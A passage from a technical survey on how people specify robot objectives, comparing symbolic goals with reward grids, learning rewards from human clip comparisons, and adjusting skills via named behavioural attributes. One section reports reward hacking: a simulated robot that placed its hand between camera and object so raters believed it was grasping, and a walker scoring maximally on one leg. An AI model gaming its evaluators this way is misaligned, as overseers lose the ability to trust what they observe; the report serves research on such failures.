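In the experiments described so far, researchers or their software wrote the symbolic goals. The owner of a household robot would have to write them without a researcher's training, and researchers often assume that this is easier than writing a reward. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), for example, treats as fact that reward functions are an unintuitive way to specify objectives. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested the assumption by asking people to write both. In the main study, participants wrote a correct reward more than twice as often as a correct goal.

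### Two forms to fill in

The study used three simulated worlds. In the first, a robot carries a suitcase around a small workspace. In the second, a robot stacks blocks. In the third, a self-driving car has to pick up a passenger, drop them off and keep itself charged. Each world has six or seven facts and four or five actions, including an exit action that ends the task. An action always has the same result in the same state.

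Fifteen people watched a video of a behaviour in each world and then specified an objective that would produce it. To write a goal, they picked from a list the facts that the robot should achieve. To write a reward, they filled in a grid of scores with one cell for every combination of a fact and an action, so seven facts and five actions make 35 cells. Each time the robot acts, it earns that action's scores for all the facts that are true at the time. If the cell for "holding the suitcase" and "exit" contains 50, the robot earns 50 points for ending the task with the suitcase in its hand.

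Everyone used both formats in all three worlds, in random order, which produced 45 goals and 45 rewards. The researchers compared each goal with the correct list of facts. For each reward, they ran value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best behaviour under a given reward, and checked whether that behaviour matched the video. Another 15 people did the reverse task, predicting behaviour from a given goal or reward.

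Only six of the 15 participants who wrote specifications described themselves as novices, and five had taken an AI course.

### Specifying too little or too much

Rani and colleagues call an objective correct if the behaviour in the video is one of the best ways to satisfy it. A correct objective is *underspecified* if some other behaviour would satisfy it equally well. It is *overspecified* if it singles out the right behaviour but a smaller objective would do so too. The size of a goal is the number of facts in it, and the size of a reward is the number of nonzero cells.

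Suppose a robot is standing next to a suitcase in the hall. The video shows it picking up the suitcase, carrying it to the storeroom and putting it on the left shelf. Putting it on the right shelf would take just as many steps.

| Goal | Shortest way to achieve it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Suitcase on a shelf | Use either shelf | Underspecified |
| Suitcase on left shelf | As in the video | Correct and minimal |
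| Suitcase on left shelf; robot in storeroom | As in the video | Correct but overspecified |
| Suitcase on left shelf; robot holding suitcase | None, because both cannot be true | Incorrect |

A reward grid with 50 points for exiting while the suitcase is on the left shelf, and zeros elsewhere, is correct and minimal. An all-zero grid makes all behaviours equally good, so by these definitions it is correct but underspecified.

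The paper also gives a recipe for turning any correct goal into a correct reward, which works for a goal with one fact but can fail with two. The recipe puts the same positive score under "exit" for each goal fact and zero everywhere else, so the scores add up. If the robot earns 50 points for each fact in the third row of the table, it can go straight to the storeroom without the suitcase and exit with 50. Delivering the suitcase earns 100 but takes two more steps, so it is the better choice only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.71. Most systems use a higher value, but the threshold rises when the missing fact takes more steps to achieve.

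People mostly put in too much detail, although the researchers had expected them to leave out too much. Only two of the 45 goals and one of the 45 rewards were correct and minimal, while six goals and 16 rewards were correct but overspecified. Extra detail does no harm in the world it was written for, but it can rule out a better solution when circumstances change.

### Why most of the goals were wrong

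Rani and colleagues followed the main study with two smaller variants.

| Version | People | Objectives in each format | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also show facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase world only, one score per fact | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The most common mistake in the main study was to include a fact that was true during the task but not at the end. For example, the robot holds the suitcase for part of the video, then puts it down. A participant who listed both "holding the suitcase" and its final location had asked for something impossible, like the last goal in the example above. These people were describing a procedure, as anyone might when asking a colleague to pick up a suitcase and take it to the storeroom. One table in the paper lists all the wrong goals as incomplete, but according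 to the text, 75% contained incorrect additions and hardly any merely left something out.

This habit does less harm in the reward grid, where a few points for moving while holding the suitcase only add to the reward for something the robot has to do anyway. The scoring also slightly favored rewards, because it counted four underspecified rewards as correct but counted a goal as wrong if it left out a necessary fact. Without those four, 38% of the rewards would have been correct, still about twice the figure for goals.

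In the first variant, animations drew attention to each fact that became false. The share of correct goals rose to 73%, which suggests that many people in the main study had overlooked those changes. But only five people took part, and a single answer accounts for the difference between 73% and 67%. Rewards improved too, so the new participants may have been better at the task.

The other variant removed actions from the reward form, so people gave one score to each fact. Rani and colleagues conclude from the equal results that actions had helped people write rewards in the main study. The numbers don't support this well, because people wrote correct rewards more often without actions than with them, although they worked with only one of the three worlds in this variant.

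The mistake is better established than the percentages because a much larger study also found it. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 409 people programmed a simulated household robot, each using one of four methods. Those who stated only goals wrote correct programs 60% of the time, compared with 72% for those who wrote step-by-step instructions. Of the people who got a goal-only program wrong, 34% had listed a goal for every step instead of the final outcome. But goal programs needed fewer than half as many blocks as step-by-step programs, and they worked better than if-then rules on a task with many possible starting arrangements. The experiment gave users three priority levels instead of numerical rewards because its designers feared that users would struggle with numbers.

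People also describe procedures when someone has just told them the outcome. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, told 30 people that a patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor must have an X-ray file, and asked them to instruct a hospital robot in their own words. Almost all of them (97%) gave several commands, but simply requesting the two outcomes would count as several commands. The clearer evidence is that 77% used words such as "then" or "next", although nothing in the task required a particular order.

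The same people then built plans from a menu of actions. Among those whose plans achieved both outcomes, the average plan had 9.5 actions, and software could remove about half of them because later actions implied them. For instance, a robot told to deliver ibuprofen already has to fetch it. For each remaining action, the system then asked whether the person cared about the action itself or only about its result. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for rewards, in which the person keeps asking why each objective matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", for example. The paper covers the method and its theory but doesn't cover how well people use it.

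Another solution would be to accept a procedure instead of a goal. In a reward machine, "holding the suitcase" can be a stage on the way to "suitcase on left shelf", so a list of conditions that can't all be true at once could still work as a sequence. Rani and colleagues suggest testing reward machines next.

### Effort, time and preference

People preferred goals, even though they made more mistakes with them. Of the 15 who wrote specifications, 13 found goals easier and 11 found them more intuitive. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated the mental demand of writing a goal at 9.4 on average, compared with 12.7 for a reward. They took 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward. The statistical tests treat the three answers from each person as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. But goals were also quicker to write in both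 variants, taking 93 seconds compared with 167 for rewards in one and 84 compared with 120 in the other.

The participants also rated their own performance, at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. A high number seems to mean success, since the averages were above 15 in the much easier prediction task. If so, the participants felt more successful writing goals, even though they got goals wrong more often. People who find a format easy and feel sure of their answer have little reason to check it, so a robot that accepts written goals should probably show its user what it intends to do.

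Some of the extra effort may come from the grid, because picking a few facts from a list of seven is less work than deciding which of 35 cells to fill. Rani and colleagues suggest that a better interface might narrow the gap.

### Reading an objective

The 15 people in the prediction task saw a correct goal or reward and chose which of three videos it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, a difference of one answer out of 45. Neither the time they took nor the mental demand they reported differed significantly, but 13 of the 15 found it easier to predict from goals. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so people evidently understood both formats. With scores this high, though, the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference between them.

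More expressive symbols can be much harder to read. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules in signal temporal logic for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid. The participants, some of whom knew formal methods, had to judge whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. Their average accuracy was 45%. They tended to approve whatever they saw, so they did better on valid rules than on invalid ones. This task is harder than picking a video because the reader must consider everything the rules would allow the agent to do, as an owner would need to do to know whether a robot is safe.

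### Loops, missing facts and manner

Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary. Besides the small numbers of people, they note that their worlds were simple and entirely predictable, and that agents could not get stuck in loops. The rewards would probably have done worse if loops had been possible.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without stepping into the garden. After each move, a participant could respond with anything from a mild shock to treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to +1. They added up the responses along a six-step loop that follows the path towards the house and returns through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was 1.20. A learner that maximised its total reward could therefore do better by repeating this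 loop than by going into the house.

Ho and colleagues conclude that most people use rewards to comment on whether an action was right and do not expect the learner to add them up. Only one participant's responses suited a learner that maximises reward. When 37 other people trained a single dog over several simulated days, 24 still rewarded the loop. Training a dog differs from filling in a grid, so these figures don't predict how often people would make this mistake with a robot. Thinking in steps spoiled the goals in Rani and colleagues' main study but did little harm to the rewards. It can still ruin a reward when the agent is able to repeat a step.

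The forms also listed every fact that mattered, including that the car had a battery, so participants could not forget any of them. Outside such a study, a user has to notice what is missing, and may also have to consider what the robot can sense and remember. The household robot in Ayalew and colleagues' study sensed only the room it was in and remembered nothing about the others. Of the people who got a goal-only program wrong, 20% had written a goal that contradicted the intended outcome from the robot's point of view.

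None of the three worlds tested a tacit skill. An objective was correct if it reproduced the sequence of actions in the video, and neither form had an entry for how smoothly the robot carried the suitcase.

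## A backflip learned from human comparisons

A good backflip is hard to describe with a list of facts or a grid of scores. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented a simulated robot that had learned to do one from a person who only chose between two short clips at a time. The robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg with a torso on top, and it moves in a two-dimensional world seen from the side. Its training used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. It learned to flip backwards, land upright and flip again.

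Other researchers had already trained agents on comparisons, but only on small tasks or with reward functions that were weighted sums of hand-written features. One team had tested its method only on simulated human answers. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network instead of hand-written features, and had people compare clips of one to two seconds instead of whole trajectories. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the most similar earlier work, with less than ten times as much human time.

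### The training loop

The agent never sees a score from the task itself. Its rewards come from a *reward model*, a neural network that the system fits to the person's choices. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in the simulator with its current policy, and the system records the trajectories.
2. The system cuts clips from the recordings and selects pairs of them.
3. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The system discards the "can't tell" answers.
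4. The system refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, using the Bradley-Terry model.
5. The agent trains on the new reward model with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Its behaviour changes, and so do the next clips.

The steps overlap in time, so the agent goes on practising while the person is still answering.

For step 2, the system keeps three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, predicts the person's choice with each model, and shows the person the pairs on which the three predictions differ most. Suppose the models put the chance that the person prefers the left clip at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Whatever the person answers, at least one model was badly wrong and will change a lot. Two nearly identical clips would get about 0.5 from all three models, so the system would skip them. Christiano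 and colleagues call this method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were collected at the start, using behavior from an untrained agent. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, reaching half its initial value after two million steps. New comparisons were still needed during training. When the team collected them all at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal, because its data included no behavior from a better agent. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and it played the same rally over and over.

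### What the person did not have to define

The person gave 900 answers in under an hour, spending less than four seconds on each on average. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent meanwhile practised for about 70 simulated hours. Each answer carries at most one bit, so the person supplied at most 900 bits, about as much as 113 characters of plain text. That is too little to specify how every joint should move. The agent found the movements through practice and needed the answers only to guide it towards the ones the person liked.

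The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. In symbols, it was

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05b)$$

Here ω is the speed of backward rotation, h is the robot's height and b is its backward speed. The term p is larger when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already turning. An agent trained on this formula learned to flip, but OpenAI describes the result as a lot less elegant than the flip learned from human comparisons.

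The formula has no term for landing upright or for anything like elegance. The person comparing clips could recognise a good backflip without having to define one, and chose the better-looking flip each time.

The evidence for the comparison is thin, though. The researchers both gave the feedback and judged the results, and they published videos but no success rates or ratings by outsiders. They trained two other new behaviours the same way. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent in the racing game Enduro used about 1,300 to learn to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them.

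### Results on robot and Atari tasks

To measure how well the method worked, the team needed tasks that already had a score. They hid the score from the agent, trained it on human comparisons, and then used the score to grade it. Most of the labels came from contractors who did not know the algorithm. The contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

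On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human labels nearly matched one trained on the true score. The team also tried labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot, where human labels worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

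The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each.

| Game | Result compared with training on the game score |
|---|---|
| Enduro | Better with human labels, because people gave credit for progress towards passing a car |
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 labels from the program |
| Seaquest | Close in the end with the program's labels, but slower |
| Qbert | The same with the program's labels; with human labels, the agent never beat the first level |
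| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement with the program's labels, but never equal |

DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post from the same week, is harsher, stating that the method did not work at all on Qbert and Breakout. Each result with human labels came from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

The contractors' instructions also limit what these results can show. For Hopper's standard task, contractors were told to judge first by the rightward movement of the robot's centre and to break ties by its height. A programmer could write that rule in a line or two. The robot results therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal that somebody already knew how to define. The backflip is a better test of whether comparisons can convey tacit knowledge, but nobody measured the result.

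### The cost in labels

DeepMind wrote that the number of comparisons, several hundred to several thousand per task, would have to fall for real-world use. But Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labels at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. That is reasonable for a laboratory that trains one agent in a simulator, but less convincing for the owner of a household robot, who would have to spend an evening on every new skill.

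*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons needed in two ways. An untrained agent mostly flails, so comparing clips of its behaviour provides little information. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore before anyone gives feedback, and rewards it for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first clips people compare then show more varied behaviour. PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience each time the reward model changes, so the agent can learn from that experience again.

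| Task | System | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper backflip | 2017 system | 900 | Researchers |
| Hopper backflip | PEBBLE | 50 | Researchers |
| Waving one front leg (four-legged robot) | PEBBLE | 200 | Researchers |
| Standard walking and running | PEBBLE | 400 to 1,400 | Program |
| Closing a drawer, pressing a button, opening a window or door | PEBBLE | 2,500 to 10,000 | Program |
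| Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | PEBBLE | 25,000 to 50,000 | Program |

The backflip needed one-eighteenth as many labels as before, although the evidence is again a video and the researchers again did the labelling. The robot arm's 50,000 comparisons would take a person between 42 and 69 hours at three to five seconds per answer. By contrast, a symbolic goal such as "drawer open" takes a few seconds to write, if the robot has a detector for it.

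The program's answers were also free of mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated labellers with human-like flaws. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another chooses at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model. Others skip pairs in which neither clip is good, declare ties, or give more weight to the end of a clip. The team tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks.

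Ties and skipped pairs did no harm, and on the four-legged robot they helped more than perfect answers did. Wrong answers often led to poor performance, and softening the labels to allow for a 10% error rate, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, made little difference. People would therefore probably need to give more labels than an error-free program. The best counterevidence is from 2017, when contractors' labels were at worst half as efficient as the program's on the robot tasks. At that rate, a task that takes 700 labels from the program would take 1,400 from people, which is tolerable, but nobody has shown that the same factor holds for a task that takes 50,000.

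Lee and colleagues used simulated labellers because testing every new algorithm on people would take too long, and because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the result. Both reasons are sound, but they mean that much of the evidence about learning from human preferences comes from simulated labellers.

### Label counts in 2025 and 2026

Reducing the number of labels is still a main aim of the field, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). Recent robot experiments have used anywhere from about a thousand labels per task to none, but those with the fewest labels relied on other kinds of help.

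*DAPPER* (2025) tries to show labellers pairs of behaviours that they can tell apart. In one test, where a vision-language model answered up to 1,000 queries per trial, the method's error relative to the preferred behaviour was 0.005, against 0.318 for the baseline. The number of queries tended to rise when the preference depended on four or six features instead of two. Tacit skills may therefore need more queries, since a natural walk probably depends on many more than six features.

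In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers supplied the labels by answering 400 queries about a simulated arm opening a window. PEBBLE struggled with so few labels, while a system that started from a rough hand-written reward learned faster and succeeded more often. As a hint, the screen also showed each clip's total reward above the animation, which the owner of a real robot would not have.

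The smallest count of human labels comes from *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a person labelled only five pairs of clips to teach a real robot arm to lift a banana and ten to teach it to open a drawer. These were enough because the recordings already contained the skills. Someone had steered the arm through 50 demonstrations of each task, half of them successful. The system then estimated labels for another 2,000 and 3,000 unlabelled pairs, respectively, which improved its success rate, measured over ten trials of each task. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), a researcher had suggested this kind of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

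Two other projects avoid new comparisons. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's corrections during training as signs of what they prefer, and applies this to three tasks on a real robot arm. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot learns from labelled tasks to recognise how someone prefers a task done, then labels demonstrations of a new task by itself. In simulation, its labels were 96.4% accurate, and it followed preferences 24.4 percentage points better than a robot fine-tuned without them. The robot can recognise only preferences from a list fixed in advance, and the new demonstrations must already contain the preferred behaviour.

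The drop from 900 comparisons is real progress, but it doesn't mean that five can now teach a robot a backflip, because people now record demonstrations, write a starting reward or interrupt the robot instead. For a movement that nobody can demonstrate by steering a robot arm, PEBBLE's 50 to 200 answers are a better guide to how many comparisons are needed.

### Rewards that the labels cannot tell apart

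Even unlimited labels may not identify the right reward. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding the same number to every step's reward therefore doesn't change its predictions when the clips are equally long, but can reverse what the agent does.

Suppose a robot has to walk to the kitchen, and the task ends when it gets there. Reward A gives -1 for a normal step and -3 for a stumble. Reward B adds 2 to every step, so it gives +1 for a normal step and -1 for a stumble.

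| Reward | Clip of two normal steps | Clip with one stumble | Chance that the person prefers the first clip | Kitchen in 5 steps | Wandering for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −4 | 0.88 | −5 | −100 |
| B | +2 | 0 | 0.88 | +5 | +100 |

No comparison of two such clips can distinguish A from B. Yet an agent trained on A goes straight to the kitchen, while one trained on B stays out of it for as long as possible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove the general result for tasks that can end after different numbers of steps in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their grid experiments, learning from total reward failed badly unless they added a workaround.

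The usual remedy is to make every attempt equally long, so that the extra 2 per step adds the same amount to each one and the best policy stays the same. Christiano and colleagues fixed the length in 2017 because, in the standard version of the robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls, and they did not want that to give the agent a clue about its goal. Fixed lengths work well in a simulator. For a robot that should finish a job and stop, however, the designer has to keep counting time after the job is done, and the reward model has to learn how to score that idle time.

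A second gap appears when people answer too consistently. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of gaining 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so an agent should take it. If the gain were 9, the average would be −0.5 and the agent should refuse. A person who always prefers the clip with the better outcome will rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing whether the gain is 11 or 9, so the labels are identical.

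If people answer less consistently when two outcomes are close, the proportion of each answer indicates how far apart the outcomes are. A little inconsistency is therefore useful in theory, but it hurt results in the B-Pref experiments. These findings are compatible because the theory assumes unlimited answers about every pair, while the experiments allowed at most 20,000 answers.

### Total reward or regret

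The training loop also assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this. Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but most people would surely choose the first.

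Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, meaning how much worse a clip is than the best possible behaviour. Write V*(s) for the highest total reward an agent can still earn from state s. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ that starts in s₀ and ends in s₁ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_1)\right)$$

At the start, the best possible total is −5. In the first clip, the agent takes two steps towards the goal and has three left, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second, it takes two steps away and has seven left, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Using the difference in regret instead of the difference in total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula gives a predicted chance of about 0.98 of choosing the first clip.

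To test this, the team taught people a game in which a delivery van earns or loses money on a grid, then asked them to compare short routes. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the total reward model did, but neither predicted them well. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, while guessing would score 0.69. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer people chose, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing.

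The regret model also led to good behaviour more often when there were few labels. With many labels, both models led to nearly optimal behaviour, so the standard assumption can still work. Knox and colleagues prove that infinitely many labels based on regret identify a reward whose best policies are the right ones, which removes the problem with rewards A and B. The proof assumes that people can recognise the best possible behaviour, which is plausible for a van on a small grid but doubtful for Hopper halfway through a flip.

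A wrong assumption here affects what the system learns. In the example with the goal, a model that explains the answers by total reward has to score steps towards the goal above steps away from it, although every step really has a reward of -1. The model has learned how good each action is in this particular place, which is called the *advantage*. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when these scores are treated as rewards. They could still guide the agent well where it trained. But if someone blocked the path, a step towards the goal would no longer be good, and the scores would be wrong even though the person's goal had not changed.

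Another response is to change how people answer instead of changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge by either total reward or regret. Both groups gave answers that fitted the chosen model better than those of untrained people. When people moved to a new game, the effect lasted for total reward but not for regret, which the team suspects was tiring to work out. Rewording the question also helped, but only in some settings.

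The contractors in 2017 had already received instructions of this kind. Their guide told them to decide only "on events you actually witness in the clip" and, for the Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This pushes people towards judging total reward, which matches the algorithm's assumption. However, all the participants in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments had learned the game's true reward beforehand. A person judging a backflip has no such numbers to add up, so it remains unclear which rule they follow or whether training could change it.

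### What the camera shows

People can judge only what they see in the clip. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The people comparing clips preferred this, and the reward model learned from their choices. This was reward hacking, even though the faulty reward was learned rather than written by a person.

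The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Better views are a good remedy once someone has discovered the illusion. The "can't tell" button helps only when people realise that they can't see enough, and these people thought they could see well enough to judge.

Comparisons can also correct reward hacking when people can see it. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged robot could get the maximum score on a standard walking reward while using only one leg. Anyone watching could see the fault, and after 200 human comparisons the robot walked on both legs, without anyone having to add a term about the second leg to the reward.

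Other qualities cannot be seen in a clip. The standard robot rewards penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints, because they waste energy. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties from the tasks, since a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Their agents could therefore learn from people to move in the right direction, but not to use little effort. A written penalty is better for torque, because the simulator measures it exactly. The clips in these experiments were also silent animations, so nobody could have used them to teach aibo to walk quietly.

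## Relative behavioural attributes: adjusting a skill by named qualities

Someone who picks the softer of two walks usually knows why, but a preference label records only the choice. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (ICLR 2023), Guan and colleagues built a reward function that can use the reason. The robot's owner watches one clip and asks for more or less of a named quality, such as softness. A neural network already trained to recognise that quality supplies what the owner cannot put into words.

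A *relative behavioural attribute* is a property that a trajectory can show to a greater or lesser degree. Like a predicate, it has a name that people understand, but it varies in strength instead of being only true or false. Its scores only rank clips, so softness scores of 5 and 3 mean only that the first clip is softer than the second.

Christiano and colleagues' system needed a new set of labels for every new behaviour. With relative behavioural attributes, an agent builder, such as an engineer at the robot's manufacturer, labels recorded clips and trains the reward once. Each end user can then start from that reward and adjust the agent's behaviour without labelling anything.

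### RBA-Global: a scale for each quality

The paper presents two methods. In RBA-Global, the builder takes recordings that show a skill done in different ways and puts them in order, once for each attribute. A neural network f learns to give every state s a number for each attribute α. The strength of the attribute in a trajectory is the sum of these numbers:

$$\zeta(\tau, \alpha) = \sum_{s \in \tau} f(s, \alpha)$$

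The network learns from the builder's orderings through the Bradley-Terry model, with strength in place of total reward:

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2 \mid \alpha) = \frac{e^{\zeta(\tau^1, \alpha)}}{e^{\zeta(\tau^1, \alpha)} + e^{\zeta(\tau^2, \alpha)}}$$

The symbol ≻ now means "softer than" or "takes larger steps than", so it doesn't matter which walk the builder likes. In the experiments, the team limited all strengths to between −20 and 20.

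The next step is a reward function r(s | v\*), where v\* is a list of target strengths, one for each attribute. It should give the highest total to trajectories whose own strengths v(τ) are closest to the target. The system trains it on pairs of clips and produces the labels itself:

$$\tau^i \succ \tau^j \quad \text{if} \quad \lVert v(\tau^i) - v^* \rVert < \lVert v(\tau^j) - v^* \rVert - \xi$$

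The bars stand for straight-line distance, and ξ is a small margin, so that two clips almost equally far from the target get no label. Suppose the target is softness 8 and step size −5. A clip with strengths 6 and −4 is about 2.2 away, and one with strengths 2 and −5 is 6 away, so the first clip is preferred even though its step size is slightly off.

The targets also come from the recordings. The system picks three clips at random, treats the strengths of one as the target and compares the other two with it. Two hundred clips provide about 3.9 million such combinations without further work from the builder.

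### Adjusting a walk in three answers

The owner never sees the scores. For each attribute, the system keeps a lower and an upper bound, which start at the lowest and highest strengths in the recordings. It sets the target to the midpoint, the agent adapts its policy to the new reward, and the owner watches a clip of the result. This is a binary search, so each request for more or less of an attribute halves its remaining range.

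Suppose both scales run from −16 to 16 and the owner would be happy with a softness of about 10 and a step size of about −5.

| Clip | Target softness | Target step size | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Softer, smaller steps |
| 2 | 8 | −8 | Softer, larger steps |
| 3 | 12 | −4 | Less soft |
| 4 | 10 | −4 | Good |

After the first answer, the softness must lie between 0 and 16 and the step size between −16 and 0, so the targets for the next clip are 8 and −8. The steps in that clip are too short, so the search moves the step size halfway back towards 0. In the third clip the steps are about right but the movement is too soft, and the fourth is close enough on both.

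Three corrections were enough partly because each one can convey more information than a preference label. For each of two attributes, the owner can ask for more, less or no change, so a correction has nine possible values and can convey up to about 3.2 bits. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit.

### RBA-Local: small edits to one clip

RBA-Global needs a fixed list of attributes because its target has one entry for each. RBA-Local instead learns to edit a clip, without using scales. Its reward function takes the clip the user has just seen (the anchor τ_c), one attribute α, and a direction h (more or less of α). The total reward should be highest for a clip that differs from the anchor slightly but noticeably in α and as little as possible in everything else.

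To train it, the builder collects pairs of an anchor and a good edit of it, τ_t. The system adds other clips τ_n at random from the recordings as bad edits, and again uses the Bradley-Terry form:

$$P(\tau_t \succ \tau_n \mid \alpha, h, \tau_c) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_t)}}{e^{R(\tau_t)} + e^{R(\tau_n)}}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} r(s, \alpha, h, \varphi(\tau_c))$$

Here φ is a network that condenses the anchor into a short list of numbers. If the anchor is a heavy walk with medium steps and the request is "softer", a good edit is a slightly softer walk with medium steps. A creeping walk would be too soft, and a soft walk with tiny steps would also change the step size, which the user didn't ask for.

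New attributes don't enlarge the input, so one model could in principle cover a large vocabulary. But the search is slower, because each answer changes the behaviour only slightly, and the labels are harder to collect. RBA-Global can use any varied set of clips, whereas this method needs pairs that differ in only one respect and by just enough. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about how much is enough.

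### Results in four domains

The team tested both methods in simulation, with nine attributes across four domains. For each domain, they randomly drew 20 target behaviours that did not appear in the recordings. A trial succeeded if the agent's behaviour came close enough to the target within 500 answers. The tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten buckets.

Each method had two versions, one that identified the attribute by a number and one that used a description in words, which a language model had turned into a list of numbers. The baseline was the preference-learning loop with PEBBLE's improvements. The researchers helped it by skipping reinforcement learning and letting it choose its best behaviour from a large set produced by the policies that generated the recordings. Each cell below gives the share of targets reached and the average number of answers in the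 successful trials.

| Domain and attributes | RBA-Global | RBA-Global, words | RBA-Local | RBA-Local, words | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: step size, softness | 100%; 3.75 | 95%; 3.78 | 95%; 5.47 | 90%; 5.16 | 100%; 84.6 |
| Lane-Change: sharpness of steering, distance to the car behind | 95%; 3.95 | 100%; 3.05 | 70%; 7.07 | 90%; 5.78 | 100%; 162.3 |
| Manipulator: speed of the arm, unsteadiness | 100%; 2.8 | 100%; 2.5 | 70%; 12.23 | 80%; 10.75 | 60%; 159.5 |
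| Snake: width of the bends, compression, speed | 85%; 4.17 | 80%; 6.38 | 55%; 6.45 | 60%; 4.17 | 5%; not given |

Wherever the baseline has an average, it needed at least 13 times as many answers as either method, so the paper's claim of more than an order of magnitude holds. The baseline still reached every Walker and Lane-Change target, so in those domains named attributes only saved the user effort. In the other two domains, they also let the user reach behaviours that comparisons could not.

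With 20 targets per domain, a single target is worth five percentage points, so the gaps between the numbered and worded versions mean little. The worded version was trained and tested on the same few descriptions, so its results are not evidence that the system would understand a new word. The team describes this version only as an alternative to numbering the attributes.

Two attributes with ten buckets each have 100 combinations, and seven error-free answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions could single out one of them. The baseline needed far more, 85 on Walker and 162 on Lane-Change, because it also had to learn from those answers that softness or steering mattered. The builder had given RBA-Global that information at the start.

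### After how many users the method pays off

The comparison should therefore include the builder's work. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues found that learning two attributes at once took about 200 labelled clips for RBA-Global and about 200 labelled pairs for RBA-Local. They argue that this effort is spread over all later users.

On Walker, each user gives an average of 84.6 answers with comparisons and 3.75 with RBA-Global, a saving of about 81. If one labelled clip counts as one answer, the total saving exceeds the builder's 200 labelled clips by the third user. On Lane-Change, each user saves about 158 answers, so the total exceeds 200 by the second user.

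However, a count of ordered clips can't be compared directly with a count of choices between two clips. The 200 clips are ordered once for softness and once for step size, so the builder has to judge each clip at least twice. If the builder has to find the orderings by comparing clips two at a time, each one takes at least log₂ 200!, or about 1,245, comparisons, because 200 clips have 200! possible orderings. The two attributes together take at least about 2,490.

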